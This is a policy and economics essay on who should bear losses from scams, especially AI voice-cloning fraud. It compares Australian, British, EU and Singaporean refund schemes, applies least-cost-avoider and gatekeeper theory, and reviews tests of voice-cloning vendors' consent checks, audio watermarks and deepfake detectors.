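Australia's parliament passed its Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025, but most of its duties do not start until March 31, 2027. The government has so far applied it to banks, telecom firms and certain digital platforms. These firms must prevent, detect, disrupt, report and respond to scams, according to *Scams Prevention Framework* by ASIC, the country's financial regulator. A single free complaints body, the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), will handle disputes with all three kinds of firm. It will begin hearing these complaints in March 2027, according to *ASIC moves to update AFCA oversight ahead of scams framework* (Martin, 2026).

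Under draft codes that the government published in May 2026, a bank would have to identify payments with a high risk of being scams and act before the money leaves. Platforms would have to check advertisements before publishing them. Telecom firms would have to take extra care with services that can hide scam traffic, such as the use of Australian numbers from overseas. The Australian Treasury's *Guide to Scams Prevention Framework rules and sector codes consultation* (2026) proposes limiting the platform duties to services with at least 200,000 monthly Australian users and global revenue above A$1 billion, so smaller platforms would have no duties and bear no share of the losses.

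The Australian Treasury's *Internal Dispute Resolution under the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026) proposes that firms in breach of their duties share the victim's loss equally, to avoid long arguments about which was more to blame. They could choose a different division only in exceptional cases and only if they all agreed. For losses under A$3,000, the Treasury expects firms to refund the victim without an investigation, since investigating could easily cost more than the refund.

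Under the A$3,000 threshold, someone who lost A$2,900 would get it all back even if no firm had done anything wrong, while someone who lost A$3,100 might get nothing. In Consumer Action Law Centre's *Joint Consumer Submission* (2026), twelve consumer and community organizations ask the government to raise the threshold to at least A$10,000. Some firms reply that automatic refunds would make customers careless. The Business Council of Australia's *Scams Prevention Framework* (2026) proposes capping liability so that people take more care with very large payments, citing the British limit of £85,000.

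The consumer groups' submission describes how Neville and Lillian (not their real names), a couple in their eighties, lost about A$100,000 over 48 hours after Neville called a number in a fake Microsoft warning. The scammers made more than 100 transactions, but the couple's bank did not step in until another bank alerted it. Under the present system, the couple recovered A$11.20, and the complaints body found in the bank's favor. The new framework would set specific duties against which that body could test the bank's conduct, and this might well have changed the result.

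### Britain's split between two banks

The United Kingdom goes further. Since October 7, 2024, it has made payment firms refund victims of "authorised push payment" scams even when the firms have done nothing wrong. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) gives the legal definition, which requires that a scammer deceived a consumer into sending money to an account the consumer does not control. It also requires that either the recipient is not the person the consumer meant to pay or the payment is not for the purpose the consumer intended.

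The victim's bank refunds up to £85,000 and may deduct an excess of up to £100. It then collects half the cost from the bank that held the scammer's account, as the Payment Systems Regulator's *Practical insights for consumers and firms* explains. The victim's bank can refuse to refund a customer who was complicit or particularly careless. The scheme does not cover card payments, international transfers or cryptocurrency, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*.

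Many large banks had already promised refunds under a voluntary code that began in 2019. In 2023 the code's members refunded 68% of their customers' losses, while most other firms refunded 17%. The new rules changed incentives the most for receiving banks, which had generally paid nothing and so had little financial reason to look for scammers among their own customers.

The regulator commissioned Frontier Economics, a consulting firm, to evaluate the scheme. The firm's *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026) found that losses were 21%, or £73 million a year, lower in the first nine months under the new rules than in April to December 2023. The number of scam payments was 12% lower, but it rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mainly because of smaller scams such as fake online sales.

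Frontier Economics had no comparison group of banks outside the refund rules, so it had to infer how much of the fall in fraud was due to the rules. Its best evidence is that fraud fell most at the firms with the highest rates beforehand, which had the most to gain from improving. That is consistent with the rules reducing fraud, but unusually high rates also tend to fall back toward the average without any change in policy. Interviews with payment firms provide more direct support, since several described the rules as a major reason for their new investment in fraud controls.

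The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* puts the refund rate at 97% for claims the scheme covers and 65% for all claims, up from 54% before. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that firms returned 88% of the money in reimbursable claims, or £316 million, in the first 18 months. The 88% is lower than the 97% at least partly because it counts money that firms don't have to refund, such as losses above the cap. The 65% is the most relevant figure for a victim who doesn't yet know whether the scheme applies.

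Some of the fraud may have moved to international transfers, which the scheme does not cover. Losses to international transfer scams rose by £39 million a year. If the rules caused all of that increase, the net reduction in fraud would be £34 million, less than half of the headline figure. Counting this increase and some scams that victims had not yet reported, Frontier Economics estimates that the policy's overall effect was between a loss of £4 million a year and a gain of £8 million. Without those two adjustments, the estimate is a gain of £17 million to £29 million. Neither range includes a value for the distress that victims avoided.

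The prediction that refunds would make people careless has little support so far. Firms rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care. This measure is imperfect because the firms decide what counts as enough care and apply very different standards. One rejected more than a quarter of its claims on this ground, and others rejected none.

### The EU's claim against platforms

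Negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025. Under the agreement, a payment firm must fully refund a customer deceived by a scammer posing as that firm, provided the customer reports the fraud to the firm and the police. A payment firm that lacks the required fraud controls must also cover the resulting losses.

The agreement then lets the payment firm recover money from an online platform that knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it. The victim deals only with the payment firm, which is better equipped than most victims to pursue a technology company. Telephone companies would have to cooperate with payment firms against fraud, but the agreement doesn't appear to require them to pay any of the refunds. The regulation has a long transition period, so it has produced no results yet.

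### A $10,000 payment to a cloned voice

Suppose a caller uses a clone of a child's voice to plead with the child's parent for $10,000 to pay a lawyer after a car crash. The parent logs in to their own bank account and transfers the money to a domestic account the caller names. For simplicity, assume the loss is 10,000 in the local currency wherever the parent lives.

The first question, before who pays, is whether the scheme covers a payment that the victim authorized. Banks have traditionally refunded payments that a thief made without the customer's knowledge, but not payments that the customer chose to make. The parent authorized the payment, though they were deceived about the reason for it.

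| Scheme | Does it cover this authorized payment? | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | No | The parent bears S$10,000 |
| Australia (draft rules) | Yes | One firm in breach pays A$10,000, two pay A$5,000 each, and three pay about A$3,333 each. If no firm broke its duties, the parent bears A$10,000 |
| United Kingdom | Yes | The two banks pay £4,950 each and the parent bears a £100 excess, or the banks pay £5,000 each if there is no excess |
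| European Union (2025 agreement) | Not under the refund rule, since the caller posed as a child and not as the bank | The parent bears €10,000, unless the bank lacked the required fraud controls |

The parent's claim in Singapore would fail on several grounds. IMDA's *Public consultation on Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams* (2023) describes the framework as covering unauthorized transactions, and this one was authorized. The scammer also posed as a relative rather than a business or government body, and used a voice call. If the scammer had sent a text message posing as the bank and used the parent's password to take the money, the bank, the telecom firm or the parent, considered in that order, would bear the full S$10,000 loss.

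In Australia the result would depend on what the firms did. The telecom firm might be in breach if the call came from overseas with an Australian number and the firm did nothing to block or flag it. The parent's bank might be in breach if it ignored an unusually large payment to a new recipient. The parent would have trouble finding out either fact without help, so each firm would have to give the parent a statement of how it complied. The consumer groups want that statement to include evidence from the particular case.

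Only the British parent could be fairly confident of a refund, and the caller could get around the refund scheme by asking for the money in cryptocurrency or through a foreign account. If the loss were £100,000, the banks would have to refund at most £85,000, though some choose to pay more.

None of the four schemes makes the AI vendor pay anything. Australia's draft addresses this most directly. It would bar firms from reducing their share by blaming a company outside the framework. If the vendor had skipped a consent check and the bank had ignored a suspicious payment, the bank would still pay the full A$10,000. The Australian Treasury reasons that otherwise the victim would bear part of the loss even though a firm had admitted breaking its duties. This rule protects the parent but gives the vendor no financial reason to add the check. The government could change that by extending the framework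 to AI vendors, since banks, telecom firms and platforms are only the first sectors it covers.

### Waiting for the other firms

Sharing a duty can also weaken it, because each firm may leave the precautions to the others. Suppose that a bank and a telephone company would each have to spend $3 million a year to meet their duties. If either or both fail, victims can claim a total of $5 million a year. The following table compares equal shares, as in Australia's draft, with a fixed order in which the bank pays first, as in Singapore:

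| Which firms break their duties | Equal shares: bank's cost | Equal shares: telephone company's cost | Fixed order: bank's cost | Fixed order: telephone company's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $3 million | $3 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Only the bank | $5 million | $3 million | $5 million | $3 million |
| Only the telephone company | $3 million | $5 million | $3 million | $5 million |
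| Both | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $5 million | $0 |

With equal shares, two careless firms can stay careless, because each pays $2.5 million and would pay $3 million if it alone met its duties. With a fixed order in which the bank pays first, a careless bank pays $5 million whatever the telephone company does, so it has good reason to comply. The telephone company then can't count on the bank to cover the loss, and it saves $2 million by complying too.

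A fixed order is therefore a good answer to the problem of waiting, provided that the firms know their duties and expect someone to enforce them. Equal shares can also work if a regulator adds penalties. In the example, an expected penalty of just over $500,000 for each firm would make complying cheaper than joint neglect. Australia's maximum penalty is far higher, at A$50 million for each breach, according to Gilbert + Tobin (2026).

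The fixed order has two drawbacks of its own. A telephone company that badly neglected its duties pays nothing if the bank also made a small mistake. More importantly, once both firms have done everything on the list, the victim bears the whole loss and neither firm gains by inventing a better precaution. Britain's rules avoid this second problem because the banks pay whether or not they followed a list. But splitting the bill can discourage worthwhile precautions, since a British bank that spends $3 million to prevent $5 million in refunds saves itself only $2.5 million. Still, the fall in losses suggests that paying half the bill was enough to change the behavior of receiving banks that had previously paid nothing.

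Victims may also have to wait while the firms argue over who owes what. The consumer groups in Australia expect this because a firm has little reason to accept more than an equal share. They want firms to pay the victim first and settle their disagreements later. Britain already works this way. The victim's bank pays and then collects from the other bank, and firms closed 82% of claims within five business days.

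But Britain divides the cost only between payment firms, and people interviewed by Frontier Economics warned that weak incentives for other firms would make the policy less effective over time. A platform that runs a scam advertisement, a carrier that connects the call and a vendor that clones the voice can all leave the banks to pay. The EU's approach could be extended to let a bank that had refunded the parent recover the money from a vendor that had ignored earlier reports about the scammer's account. The bank would first have to find out which vendor cloned the voice. The hidden marks that China and California require could identify the vendor if the bank had the original file, but the parent usually has no recording of the phone call.

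## Which party can prevent misuse at the lowest cost

Most of the positions described so far depend on the economic idea that a duty should fall on the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest total cost. Supporters of developer duties think one safeguard in the product is cheaper than thousands of checks further down the chain, and supporters of carrier duties think the same of a check at the entrance to the telephone network. Both claims are partly empirical, so evidence could in principle settle them.

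### Calabresi's test

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. It follows that some scams are not worth preventing, because stopping them would cost more than they take from victims.

American courts often judge carelessness with a formula from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm, which is the chance of the harm multiplied by its size. In the earlier example, one voice clip in 10,000 led to a $20,000 fraud, so the expected harm was $2 a clip. A vendor would be negligent if it skipped a check that cost 50 cents a clip and would have prevented those frauds. To apply the formula, a court would have to know the cost of the check, the rate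 of fraud and the average loss, but vendors publish none of these.

To get around this, Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) proposed in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* that a court decide only which party was in the best position to compare the costs and act on the result, and make that party pay for the harm. A vendor that had to pay for every fraud committed with its clones would work out for itself whether the 50-cent check was worthwhile, using data that no court has.

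The cost of a precaution includes the good uses it prevents. If a voice-cloning vendor requires customers to read a consent script aloud, it turns away people who have already lost their voices to illness and could benefit greatly. The vendor could instead have an employee review old recordings and medical papers, but the employee's time is also a cost.

### Victims as the cheapest avoiders

Under Calabresi's test, the victim can also be the party able to prevent misuse at the lowest cost. Hanging up and calling the supposed relative takes a minute and costs almost nothing, less than any check by a vendor or carrier. In Marketplace's *Sen. Maggie Hassan on financial scams* (2026), Senator Hassan similarly advises people under pressure to slow down and talk to someone they trust.

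Some people do protect themselves this way. In 2024, Consumer Reports, the product-testing organization, asked its members about calls that imitated someone they knew. Its technology policy director quoted several replies in his Senate testimony, *Statement of Justin Brookman* (Brookman, 2025). One mother heard what sounded like her daughter crying hysterically, then opened a location-sharing app and saw that her daughter was at home. A grandfather was about to send money when he realized that if his grandson were really in trouble, the boy's mother would have called.

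Other replies show why this is a poor basis for policy. One member fell for a call from a supposed nephew despite more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence work. Another went to her bank to withdraw $5,000 and didn't believe the teller who told her it was a scam, because she was sure she had heard her grandson's voice. In a 2025 experiment by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid, listeners judged a voice clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time, and recognized a clone as artificial only about 60% of the time.

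The precaution takes little effort, but people are least able to take it when they are frightened, and the scammer's script is designed to frighten them. Because customers usually don't take the precaution, they are a poor main line of defense. In a May 2026 request to the three largest American mobile carriers, Hassan and Representative David Schweikert wrote that "too much of the burden of detection is falling on customers," according to PBS's *As losses from scams surge, Congress asks telecoms to do more*.

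### Kraakman's conditions for a gatekeeper

The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman addressed a narrower question in 1986. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, considers when the law should penalize people who neither commit a wrong nor mainly profit from it, but could have prevented it. His examples include accountants whose clients commit fraud. A gatekeeper prevents a wrong by refusing to provide something the wrongdoer needs. Kraakman's four conditions for making someone a gatekeeper are, in substance:

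1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer would deter it.
2. The potential gatekeepers lack enough private incentive to prevent it.
3. They can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever other suppliers the wrongdoer could turn to.
4. Legal rules can get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Phone scams meet the first condition fairly easily, since a thief with a 2% chance of punishment may still expect to gain from the crime even if the sentence is 20 years. They also largely meet the second. A firm can lose customers over a scandal, as Telnyx did, but vendors and carriers earn money from scammers who stay unnoticed.

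Kraakman's third condition is harder for a voice cloning vendor to meet, because a scammer it refuses can switch to a free tool. Carriers meet it more easily because a scammer has to go through one to reach an ordinary telephone number, although a carrier's signature authenticates at most the number, not the voice. Under Calabresi's test, a vendor might be the cheapest party to stop its own tool from being used in a fraud, but if the scammer then commits the same fraud with another tool, the vendor's precaution adds expense without preventing the loss. Applying Kraakman's condition therefore requires looking at the whole market, whereas a lawsuit normally concerns one vendor and one loss.

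Whether either party meets the fourth condition depends on what the checks cost and how well they work.

### Firms that cannot pay

Calabresi's approach relies on the chosen party paying for the harm, but a firm with few assets, like the voice-agent firm in the earlier example, may save money by skipping its checks. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) found that this problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability.

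Take a vendor with $250,000, about what Lovo listed in its bankruptcy filing. Each year there is a 10% chance that its customers will cause $1 million in losses, and a check costing $20,000 would cut that chance to 5%. The check is worth having, because it prevents $50,000 in expected losses. The vendor's own calculation depends on the rule:

| Rule | Vendor's expected payment without the check | With the check | Saving | Does the vendor buy it for $20,000? |
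|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $25,000 | $12,500 | $12,500 | No |
| Negligence | $25,000 | $0 | $25,000 | Yes |

The check halves the vendor's liability risk under strict liability but removes it under negligence, because a vendor that took proper care owes nothing. For thinly funded firms, this favors a specific duty, such as adopting the design safeguards that Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues propose, with protection from liability for firms that meet it. The drawback is that a careful vendor doesn't pay for the losses that remain, so it may keep offering a risky feature that does more harm than good.

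The law could also make vendors buy liability insurance instead of posting a bond. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when the insurer can see how careful the firm is, and to weaken it when the insurer can't. An insurer could easily test whether a vendor's software requires a consent script, but it would have more trouble judging how attentively the vendor's staff read complaints.

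None of this helps much with the scammer. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish wrongdoers who can't pay from those who aren't caught, two groups that earlier writers tended to treat as one. The two problems need different remedies. Requiring firms to hold assets or insurance would ensure that a known firm can pay, but it would do nothing about the unknown person who posed as the FCC's fraud team. Identity checks might reveal that person's name, but the victim might still have nothing to collect.

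### A model with two checks

The search for a single cheapest party can be misleading, because the value of one party's check depends on what the others already do. A small model with invented numbers illustrates this. Cloned-voice scams would take $10 million a year if nobody checked anything. A vendor check costs $2 million a year and stops 60% of the scams. A carrier check costs $3 million and stops 50%. At first, assume that the carrier catches half of whatever reaches it, whether or not the vendor has checked first. The table also shows the results if scams would otherwise take $20 million:

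| Checks in place | Cost of checks | Losses left, of $10 million | Total cost | Losses left, of $20 million | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Vendor only | $2 million | $4 million | $6 million | $8 million | $10 million |
| Carrier only | $3 million | $5 million | $8 million | $10 million | $13 million |
| Both | $5 million | $2 million | $7 million | $4 million | $9 million |

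The vendor is the least-cost avoider in both cases. With $10 million at stake, the carrier check is worth having if it is the only one, since it costs $3 million and prevents $5 million in losses. Once the vendor check exists, only $4 million in losses reaches the carrier. The carrier check then prevents $2 million in losses, which is less than the $3 million it costs.

With $20 million at stake, the carrier's check prevents $4 million even after the vendor's, so both are worth having. In general, the second check is worthwhile if

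*losses without any checks × share that gets past the first check × share of those that the second check stops > cost of the second check*

With these numbers, the carrier check is worth adding when losses would otherwise exceed $15 million.

This result depends on the assumption that the carrier always catches half of the scams that reach it. Skilled scammers who defeat the vendor's check may get past the carrier's too. If the carrier stopped only 25% of the scams the vendor missed, losses would have to exceed $30 million before its check was worth adding. But the carrier might catch mostly different scams, such as calls with a stock voice that no consent check covers. If it stopped 80% of what the vendor missed, its check would be worth adding even at $10 million in losses, because it would prevent $3.2 million for $3 million. In all three cases, the carrier working alone could still stop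 50% of scams. Whether its check is worth adding therefore depends on how much the two checks overlap, which can't be worked out from how well each performs separately.

The model also includes only the cloned-voice scams that the carrier's customer checks would stop, but those checks work against ordinary phone scams too. If they prevented another $4 million in losses from scams that don't involve AI, they would already pay for themselves. The question would then be whether to add the vendor's check, which would prevent $3 million in losses for $2 million. AI-related scams made up only about 4% of the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2025, so preventing ordinary scams could easily be worth more than stopping cloned voices.

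### Consumer Reports' test of six products

The best-known evidence on vendors' checks comes from a March 2025 test, which the organization announced in Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* The researchers chose six products that were free or cheap and that differed in their safeguards. They took publicly available audio of a Consumer Reports employee, as any stranger could, and tried to clone the voice with each product. They succeeded easily with four. The table combines Brookman's account of the test with prices and details from NBC Miami:

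| Product | What it required as proof of consent | What it required to open an account | Price of a clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | A ticked box or similar statement | More than a name and email | $5 |
| Speechify | A ticked box or similar statement | A name, an email or both | Free |
| PlayHT | A ticked box or similar statement | A name, an email or both | Free |
| Lovo | A ticked box or similar statement | A name, an email or both | Free |
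| Descript | A recorded consent statement | A name, an email or both | Free |
| Resemble AI | A phrase recorded in real time | More than a name and email | $1 |

Verifying a customer's identity and checking that the speaker consented are separate safeguards, and of the vendors, only Resemble AI took steps toward both. ElevenLabs knew more about its customers than Descript did, but made less effort to find out whose voices those customers were copying.

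Resemble AI's consent check failed when the researchers played a recording from a computer instead of speaking. Consumer Reports considered Descript's check easy to bypass, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). NBC Miami calls it somewhat effective, because the statement is hard to fake without first cloning the voice with another company's product. They can both be right, because the check is a real obstacle if every vendor has one, but only a minor inconvenience if a user can first clone the voice with a vendor that asks only for a ticked box. One careless vendor can therefore reduce the value of the checks that other vendors pay for.

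The test shows which products scammers could have used, but not how many scammers used them. The researchers picked the products to show a range of practices, so "four out of six" is not an estimate for the whole market. The test also does not provide a catch rate like the 60% in the model. A determined researcher who gets past a check shows that it can fail, but the same check might still deter most casual users.

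Consumer Reports recommended measures including consent recordings based on a unique script and filters for phrases common in scams. It also wants vendors to collect credit card details so that investigators can link a clip to a customer. A card requirement would cost little for a vendor that already charges, but it would end anonymous free trials. It would also help more with tracing misuse than with preventing it, since ElevenLabs already required a card when Carpenter made the fake Biden recording.

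### What the vendors have said since

Senator Hassan asked for much of the missing information in letters she sent in April 2026. In her letter to ElevenLabs, which the Joint Economic Committee (2026) published, she asked how many users had tried to clone a voice without consent, and how many of them the company caught before it generated the clone.

ElevenLabs replied in general terms through the press. It told Axios, in *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers*, that it had "a comprehensive set of safeguards," including blocks on cloning public figures, and that both software and people look for violations. *Hi mom, it's me*, a Biometric Update article about the Consumer Reports test, had already listed the block on "no-go" voices, along with customer screening and a "voice CAPTCHA," a prompt that the speaker must read aloud. The Consumer Reports researchers only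 had to tick a box to clone a voice, so the prompt evidently didn't apply to every type of clone.

The other three companies did not immediately respond to Axios. Lovo went bankrupt in May. VEED, a video-editing company that Consumer Reports did not test, already had a consent check in 2024. Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent* found that VEED and Descript both made users read a script and checked the words with transcription software, but described such hurdles as fairly easy to get around.

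In the 2025 test, Speechify asked users only to tick a box. By July 2026, when the Consumer Federation of America published its draft complaint, the company also asked them to read a script aloud, but it accepted any speech. According to the complaint, users could skip the reading by uploading an audio file. Speechify had also moved cloning in its Studio product to a plan advertised at $19 a month, although the complaint says users could get around its paywalls. The testers then typed in scripts from known scams, including a tearful plea to a grandmother for $5,000 in bail money, and the software read them all aloud. These are an advocacy group's allegations, but anyone with an account could repeat the test.

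The committee's Democratic members do not appear to have published any of the four companies' answers, though they have reported on other parts of their inquiry. In October 2026 the Joint Economic Committee (2026) released the results of a year-long investigation of Match Group, which owns Tinder. It found that views of scam profiles on Tinder had risen by more than 700% between May 2024 and December 2025, and that the company had introduced or expanded protections during the investigation. A senator's letter can evidently get a company to provide data and make changes, at least when the senator follows up for a year.

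### Watermarks and detectors on a telephone line

Watermarking costs a vendor little because software adds the mark to every audio clip automatically. Its value against phone scams depends on whether the mark survives the call. Traditional telephone service carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, so any part of the mark outside that range is lost. The carriers' compression discards more detail, and a scammer who plays the clip through a loudspeaker adds echo and background noise.

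Laboratory results suggest that audio watermarks are fragile under this kind of treatment. Yizhu Wen and colleagues, in *SoK: How Robust Is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (2025), tested nine watermarking methods against 22 types of distortion, and none survived them all. Özer and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms* (2025), found that compression by neural networks was the hardest test, even for methods trained to withstand it. Training against distortions generally helped, so a vendor could probably make a watermark that survives telephone audio better. Estimating how many watermarks survive a mobile call would require tests over many real networks, and public results of that kind seem to be scarce.

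Detectors look for traces that speech synthesis leaves, so they don't depend on the vendor's cooperation. The public test closest to real telephone conditions is now old. In the 2021 round of ASVspoof, an international competition, the organizers sent real and synthetic speech over telephone and internet-calling systems. The best detector had an equal error rate of 1.32%, so it could be set to miss 1.32% of the fakes while wrongly flagging the same percentage of real speech. In another part of the competition, with more varied sources and compression, the best rate was 15.64%.

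Newer fakes are harder to detect. Chandra and colleagues, in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), collected deepfakes that were circulating online in 2024 and ran open-source detectors on them. On audio, the detectors scored 48% lower than on earlier benchmarks, by a standard measure of how well they separate real from fake. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. The recordings came mostly from social media, so the result is better evidence about new synthesis methods than about telephone lines.

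Szabo (2024), in *Testimony of Carl Szabo*, told Congress that Pindrop had traced the fake Biden call to ElevenLabs with over 99% confidence. That figure is the company's confidence in one finding about a famous recording, which its staff had time to clean up. The case is sometimes cited as proof that detection works, but it doesn't show what share of all calls Pindrop would classify correctly.

### A detector with 1% false alarms

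Even a good detector would raise a huge number of false alarms if carriers ran it on every call. The United States has about 471 million telephone connections. Suppose each receives one call a day, 61,000 of those calls are scams with a cloned voice, and a detector catches 90% of the scams and wrongly flags 1% of lawful calls. Each day it would catch about 55,000 scams and wrongly flag about 4.7 million lawful calls. The scam figure is a guess, set deliberately high at about a thousand times the number of AI-related complaints the FBI received per day in 2025.

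| | Calls a day | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned-voice scams | 61,000 | About 55,000 |
| Lawful calls | About 471 million | About 4.7 million |

Only about one flagged call in 87 would be a scam. People would soon ignore the warnings after receiving dozens of false ones about calls from their doctors and children. The false alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 8,600 for half of the flagged calls to be scams.

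Even a perfect detector would identify synthetic speech rather than fraud. Pharmacies use artificial voices for reminders, and some people who have lost their voice use a clone of it to make ordinary calls. Carriers would also have to analyze the audio of private calls, which they don't normally do.

The same detector is much more useful on calls that already look suspicious, because there are fewer lawful calls to misjudge. If a carrier or bank first picked out 1,000 calls of which 100 were scams, the detector would flag 90 of the scams and nine lawful calls. It is therefore a better tool for a bank's fraud team, which might use it when a caller asks to move a large sum, than for a carrier screening every call.

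### What customer checks cost

Neither vendors nor carriers have published good figures for the cost of checking customers, and the FCC and the state attorneys general, who expect it to be low, give no amount either. The prices of the products provide a rough sense of scale. Suppose it costs $2 to verify one person's ID:

| Customers checked | Cost | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer of a $1 voice clone | $2 | Twice the price of the clone |
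| One subscriber at $19 a month for a year | $2 | Less than 1% of the $228 subscription |
| A vendor's million new users | $2 million | The vendor check in the model |
| Every US telephone connection, once | $942 million | More than the $893 million in AI-related losses reported to the FBI for 2025 |

An ID check would be a small expense for a voice-cloning vendor that sells subscriptions, but it could end the sale of single clones for a dollar. Carriers could avoid most of the cost of checks by investigating only customers who make large numbers of calls. If there were 100,000 such customers and each thorough investigation cost $50, carriers would spend $5 million. They would miss scammers who make only a few calls from an ordinary mobile phone, to whom the vendor's ID check may be the only one that applies.

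Checks also raise scammers' costs, which matters most in cheap, high-volume fraud. Brookman cites research in which AI cut the cost of a personalized scam email from $4.60 to 12 cents. An operation that has to buy a new $5 account after every few attempts would lose much of that saving. The $5 would do little to deter someone who expects to take $20,000 from one family.

How much to spend on prevention depends on the size of the losses, which is also disputed. Hassan told Marketplace that Americans had lost $260 billion to scammers in the past year, more than 12 times the FBI's total for reported cybercrime in 2025. Much of the gap presumably comes from victims who don't report their losses, though the two figures may also cover different kinds of fraud. If AI-related losses were also 12 times the reported $893 million, they would be close to $11 billion, and many checks that look wasteful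 at the reported figure would be worth their cost.

### Measuring the overlap

To identify which party can prevent misuse at the lowest cost, researchers would need to know what each check costs, including the lawful customers it turns away, and which scams only that check stops. The vendors could provide some of this information by answering Hassan's questions, but their records would leave out the clones they never noticed.

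A controlled test could fill much of the gap. Testers could try to clone the voices of 1,000 volunteers using methods known from real scams, then use the successful clones in calls to other volunteers, opening telephone accounts as a scammer would. If 400 clones got past the vendors, the test would measure the share that carriers stopped to within about four percentage points. That is precise enough to tell the 25% in the model from the 80%, and so to show whether the second check was worth adding. But the testers might be more or less skilled than real criminals, so they would need to compare their results with a sample of actual cases in which the victim had kept a recording.

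The test would not show whether blocked scammers gave up or went elsewhere. To find out, regulators could introduce the checks at different times in different places and compare losses. The FCC's proposed later start date for smaller carriers would provide one such comparison. Small carriers differ from large ones in other ways, so researchers would have to compare changes in each group's losses, not just their levels. They would also have to count losses across all carriers and vendors, since a scam that only moved from one company to another would otherwise look like one that was prevented.

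## How much a supplier must know before it is liable

In most areas of law, a fraud victim seeking compensation from a firm must show that the firm was at fault, not just that it could have stopped the fraud cheaply. The fault standard varies widely. Some rules make a careful supplier pay for harm it knew nothing about, while others protect one that kept serving customers it knew were breaking the law.

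### Five fault standards

The main standards, from the strictest on suppliers to the mildest, are:

| Standard | What a victim or regulator must show about the supplier | A rule that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | It sold a defective product that caused the harm | The American rule on manufacturing defects |
| Negligence, or "reason to know" | It was careless, or had information that pointed clearly to the misuse | The rule against lending a car to someone who is visibly drunk |
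| Knowledge or conscious avoidance | It knew of the wrong or deliberately avoided finding out | The Telemarketing Sales Rule |
| Actual knowledge after notice | Someone told it about the specific wrong and it failed to act | The EU's Digital Services Act, for companies that host content |
| Intent | It meant to further the wrong | US copyright law on services that customers use for piracy |

Under strict liability, a bottler whose bottle explodes in a customer's hand must pay even if it inspected every bottle. Strict liability is harder to apply to a voice cloning tool that works as its maker intended. The victim would have to argue that the design is defective, and courts often judge design by a standard close to reasonable care.

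Negligence and "reason to know" overlap, but they can lead to different results. A vendor may be liable for negligence because it never looked for misuse. Under the usual American definition, a vendor has reason to know of misuse only if it already holds information from which a reasonable person would infer it, and the vendor doesn't have to look for more.

The FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule forbids giving "substantial assistance or support" to a telemarketer while knowing, or consciously avoiding knowing, that the telemarketer is breaking certain parts of the rule. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld an order making a payment processor jointly liable for about $1.7 million that fraudulent telemarketers had taken. The processor had opened accounts for them despite plain warning signs. A voice cloning vendor could be liable in the same way if its customer used a cloned voice to sell worthless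 insurance. But the rule defines telemarketing as a campaign to sell something or raise charitable donations, so it probably doesn't cover a caller who pretends to be someone's grandson and asks for bail money.

Under the Digital Services Act, a complaint gives a host actual knowledge if a diligent host could tell from it, without detailed legal analysis, that the content was illegal. The act applies this test to hosted content, but a legislature could also apply it to complaints about a voice vendor's customers.

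### *Twitter v. Taamneh*

The Supreme Court has moved American law on secondary liability toward the mild end of this scale. In 2017 a gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub on behalf of the Islamic State. Relatives of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal law that imposes liability on anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to such an attack. They argued that the companies knew the group was recruiting and raising money on their services and had done too little to remove it.

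The Court unanimously ruled for the companies in May 2023. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in someone else's wrong, and the companies' general knowledge that some users were terrorists was not enough. The companies had treated the Islamic State like their billions of other users, and the family had not connected the companies' services to this particular attack.

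The Court treated knowledge and assistance as partial substitutes, so a supplier that gives a great deal of help may be liable on weaker evidence of what it knew. It did not require proof in every case that the supplier wanted the crime to happen. It also allowed for claims against suppliers that provide a routine service in an unusual way. One of its examples was a 1943 case in which a drug company mailed a small-town doctor far more morphine than any normal practice could need. The company's dealings with that one buyer supported a conspiracy conviction, but did not make it liable for drug abuse in general.

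### *Cox v. Sony*

Cox Communications, an internet service provider, had much more specific information about its customers than Twitter did about the Istanbul attack. According to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026), Sony and other music companies relied on more than 163,000 notices about customers' piracy. They argued that Cox kept repeat offenders for their subscription fees while disconnecting people who didn't pay their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. An appeals court agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to the piracy but ordered the damages to be recalculated.

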